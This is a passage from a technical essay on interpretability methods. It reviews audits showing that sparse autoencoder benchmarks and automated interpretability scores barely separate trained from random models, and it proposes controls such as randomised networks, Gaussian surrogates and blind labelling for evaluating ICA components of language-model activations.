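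Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shuffled the decoder of a public Gemma SAE, so that each feature was active on the same text as before but had another feature's direction. The interpretability score stayed at 0.79 and the five-feature probing score at 0.86, but the causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant baseline for readability, and it did much worse. Only about 30 percent of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7, though that is still a lot for features that start from random projections.

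Chanin also tested an SAE with entirely random weights, adjusting its threshold so that the usual number of features were active.

| Score | Public SAE | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, five features | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Interpretability | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, ten features | 0.046 | 0.002 |

Chanin describes the audit as complementary to the work of Korznikov and colleagues, but these results qualify their conclusion. The scores separate a trained SAE from a completely random one, although on probing the random SAE still achieves about two thirds of the trained SAE's margin over guessing. ICA should also have to beat that kind of baseline, not just the 50 percent expected from guessing.

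### How reliable the benchmarks are

Liu and Han used the SAEBench benchmark to compare ICA with SAEs. Most of Chanin's audit examines whether the benchmark's tests can rank methods at all. Chanin reran each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores as SAEs trained, and checked most of the tests on simulated data with known features.

Targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether removing a few features damages one classifier without damaging the others, did badly on all three. When SAEBench removed ten features from the Gemma SAE with 16,384 features, the score averaged 0.037 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.015. By Chanin's rule, the scores from two single runs would have to differ by about 0.06, more than the average score, before we could conclude that one SAE was better. With 50 or more features removed, the score of every SAE tested fell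 as training continued. In the simulation, the ten-feature score had a rank correlation of −0.03 with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. Chanin recommends against using the test.

Liu and Han's finding that ICA beats SAEs when few components are removed deserves very little weight, because it comes from this test. The test rates a half-trained SAE above a fully trained one, so it can't be trusted to show which of two different methods is better.

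Sparse probing was more reliable. In the simulation, its one-feature accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the SAEs matched the true directions. On a larger Gemma SAE, a gap of about 0.035 with one feature, or 0.012 with five, was enough to rule out seed noise. A newer version with 113 tasks was the most reliable test in the audit, but even it could not reliably separate variants of the same design. The simulated tasks were too easy with 16 features, where nearly every SAE exceeded 99 percent accuracy.

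ICA's consistent lead over PCA in probing is therefore less doubtful than its lead over SAEs in perturbation. Small gaps between ICA and SAEs in probing could easily be noise. Chanin validated the test only on SAEs, so using it to rank ICA against PCA is an extrapolation.

### Interpretability scores on untrained transformers

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder and left the language model intact. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the opposite. They trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each:

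- the normal trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the embedding each time a token occurs.

For each SAE, a Llama model described 100 features and then used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text activated the feature. In many settings, untrained and randomised models scored close to trained ones, and in Pythia-6.9B the curves overlap. The gap was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

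The noise version kept all the trained weights, but a word no longer produced the same vector each time it appeared. This version scored near chance, so the scores depended heavily on consistent token embeddings, which even an untrained network has.

The average score does not reflect a difference between the features in trained and randomised models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In randomised models, features tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained models, they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, and some were both spread over many tokens and well described.

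An automatic description can hide the fact that a feature detects a particular word. One feature from a fully randomised model was active on the token "Stark" in all its top examples, which were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic description was about people or entities that possess or have authority over something.

Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought the scoring procedure partly explained them. Even if they are right, relying on such scores is still a problem.

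### Why an entropy index would find words in an untrained network

Projection pursuit is probably at least as exposed to this problem as SAEs are. Suppose an untrained network with 768 dimensions gives each token a random embedding whose entries have variance 1. If we project onto the embedding of a word that makes up 0.1 percent of the text, the projection is about $\sqrt{768}$, or 28, when that word occurs and roughly a standard Gaussian value otherwise, which gives an excess kurtosis of about 186.

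That is not far from the 298 of Liu and Han's "after" component in the trained GPT-2 Small. The direction in the untrained network is real, so it would reappear in new documents and would also pass the statistical checks against sampling noise. Anyone could label it, even though the network has not learned anything.

Later untrained layers need not hide such directions. Heap and colleagues point out that multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ preserves superposition. If the activation is $x = \sum_i a_i f_i$, then

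$$Wx = \sum_i a_i\,(W f_i)$$

The strengths keep their heavy tails even though the directions change. The argument is even stronger for ICA, because if $W$ is invertible, whitening removes its effect except for a rotation. The component scores available to FastICA are therefore the same before and after the layer. PCA lacks this property because $W$ changes the variances. This is only an approximation of a real transformer layer, which also has nonlinear parts and mixes in other tokens, but it shows how structure that ICA finds in the activations could come from the input while appearing to come from the network.

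In Liu and Han's audit, 54 components had labels for single words. An untrained network could produce many components like these, but not one that groups related words, because its embeddings for words like "king" and "queen" are unrelated.

Trained embeddings can produce interpretable components without any processing by later layers. Liu and Han ran ICA on Qwen's token embeddings and found that "king" and "queen" share a component labelled "royal", while "queen" and "actress" share one labelled "woman, female". When a component like this appears in the residual stream, it may have come directly from the embedding.

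Dependence on context is better evidence of learned computation, but it isn't conclusive. Attention with random weights still mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one. With trained embeddings, that mixture would carry some information about the topic, so a component like "gaming language" might appear even in a network whose other weights are random. A component for referring back to one of two alternatives would be much harder to get this way.

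### Controls for entropy-index directions

The most informative control would therefore be to fit ICA to randomised networks, using the same documents, rescaling and number of components as for the trained one. One of these networks should be fully untrained and another should keep the trained embeddings. Any kind of component that is as common in the untrained network as in the trained one can't be credited to training. If keeping the trained embeddings produces further kinds, those can't be credited to the later layers. The comparison should count labels by type as well as in total, because Heap and colleagues found that most of the difference doesn't show up in the total. Finding the same components in trained and randomised networks wouldn't show that they are useless, since a trained network still needs to represent the word it is processing.

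Heap and colleagues have run this control for SAEs, and Klindt and colleagues ran a related one on untrained copies of an image network.

*Surrogate data with matched covariance* would test whether the shape of the distribution matters. The analyst runs FastICA on Gaussian surrogates and then projects the real activations onto the resulting directions. Whitened Gaussian data have the same distribution in every direction, so these directions are effectively a random rotation of the whitened space. If people could label them as easily as the real ICA components, the search for non-Gaussian directions would have added nothing beyond whitening.

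Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar control for SAEs. In the frozen-decoder results above, they drew the random directions from a Gaussian with the activations' covariance. Compared with drawing directions evenly from the whole space, this raised the variance explained from 0.43 to 0.57 and the one-feature probing score from 0.67 to 0.69. Some of an SAE's apparent performance can therefore be obtained from the covariance alone.

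Neither control helps much if the annotator knows which directions are supposed to be meaningful. In *blind labelling*, the annotator would label a mixed pool of ICA components, whitened principal components, random directions and, ideally, components from an untrained network, without knowing each direction's kurtosis or which method produced it. A second person would then match the labels to directions on new text. Fifty directions of each kind would usually be enough to distinguish an 85 percent success rate from a 60 percent one. The blinding wouldn't be perfect, because an experienced annotator might guess that examples with the same word came from ICA.

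The automatic scoring by Cunningham and colleagues and the word-intruder test by Musil and Mareček are partial versions of this control. Liu and Han's audit had no such comparison.

Agreement between repeated fits also needs a random baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the agreement between SAEs trained from different random starts with the agreement between random dictionaries. With limited computing power, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between the SAEs' directions was still within 1.5 percent of the random value.
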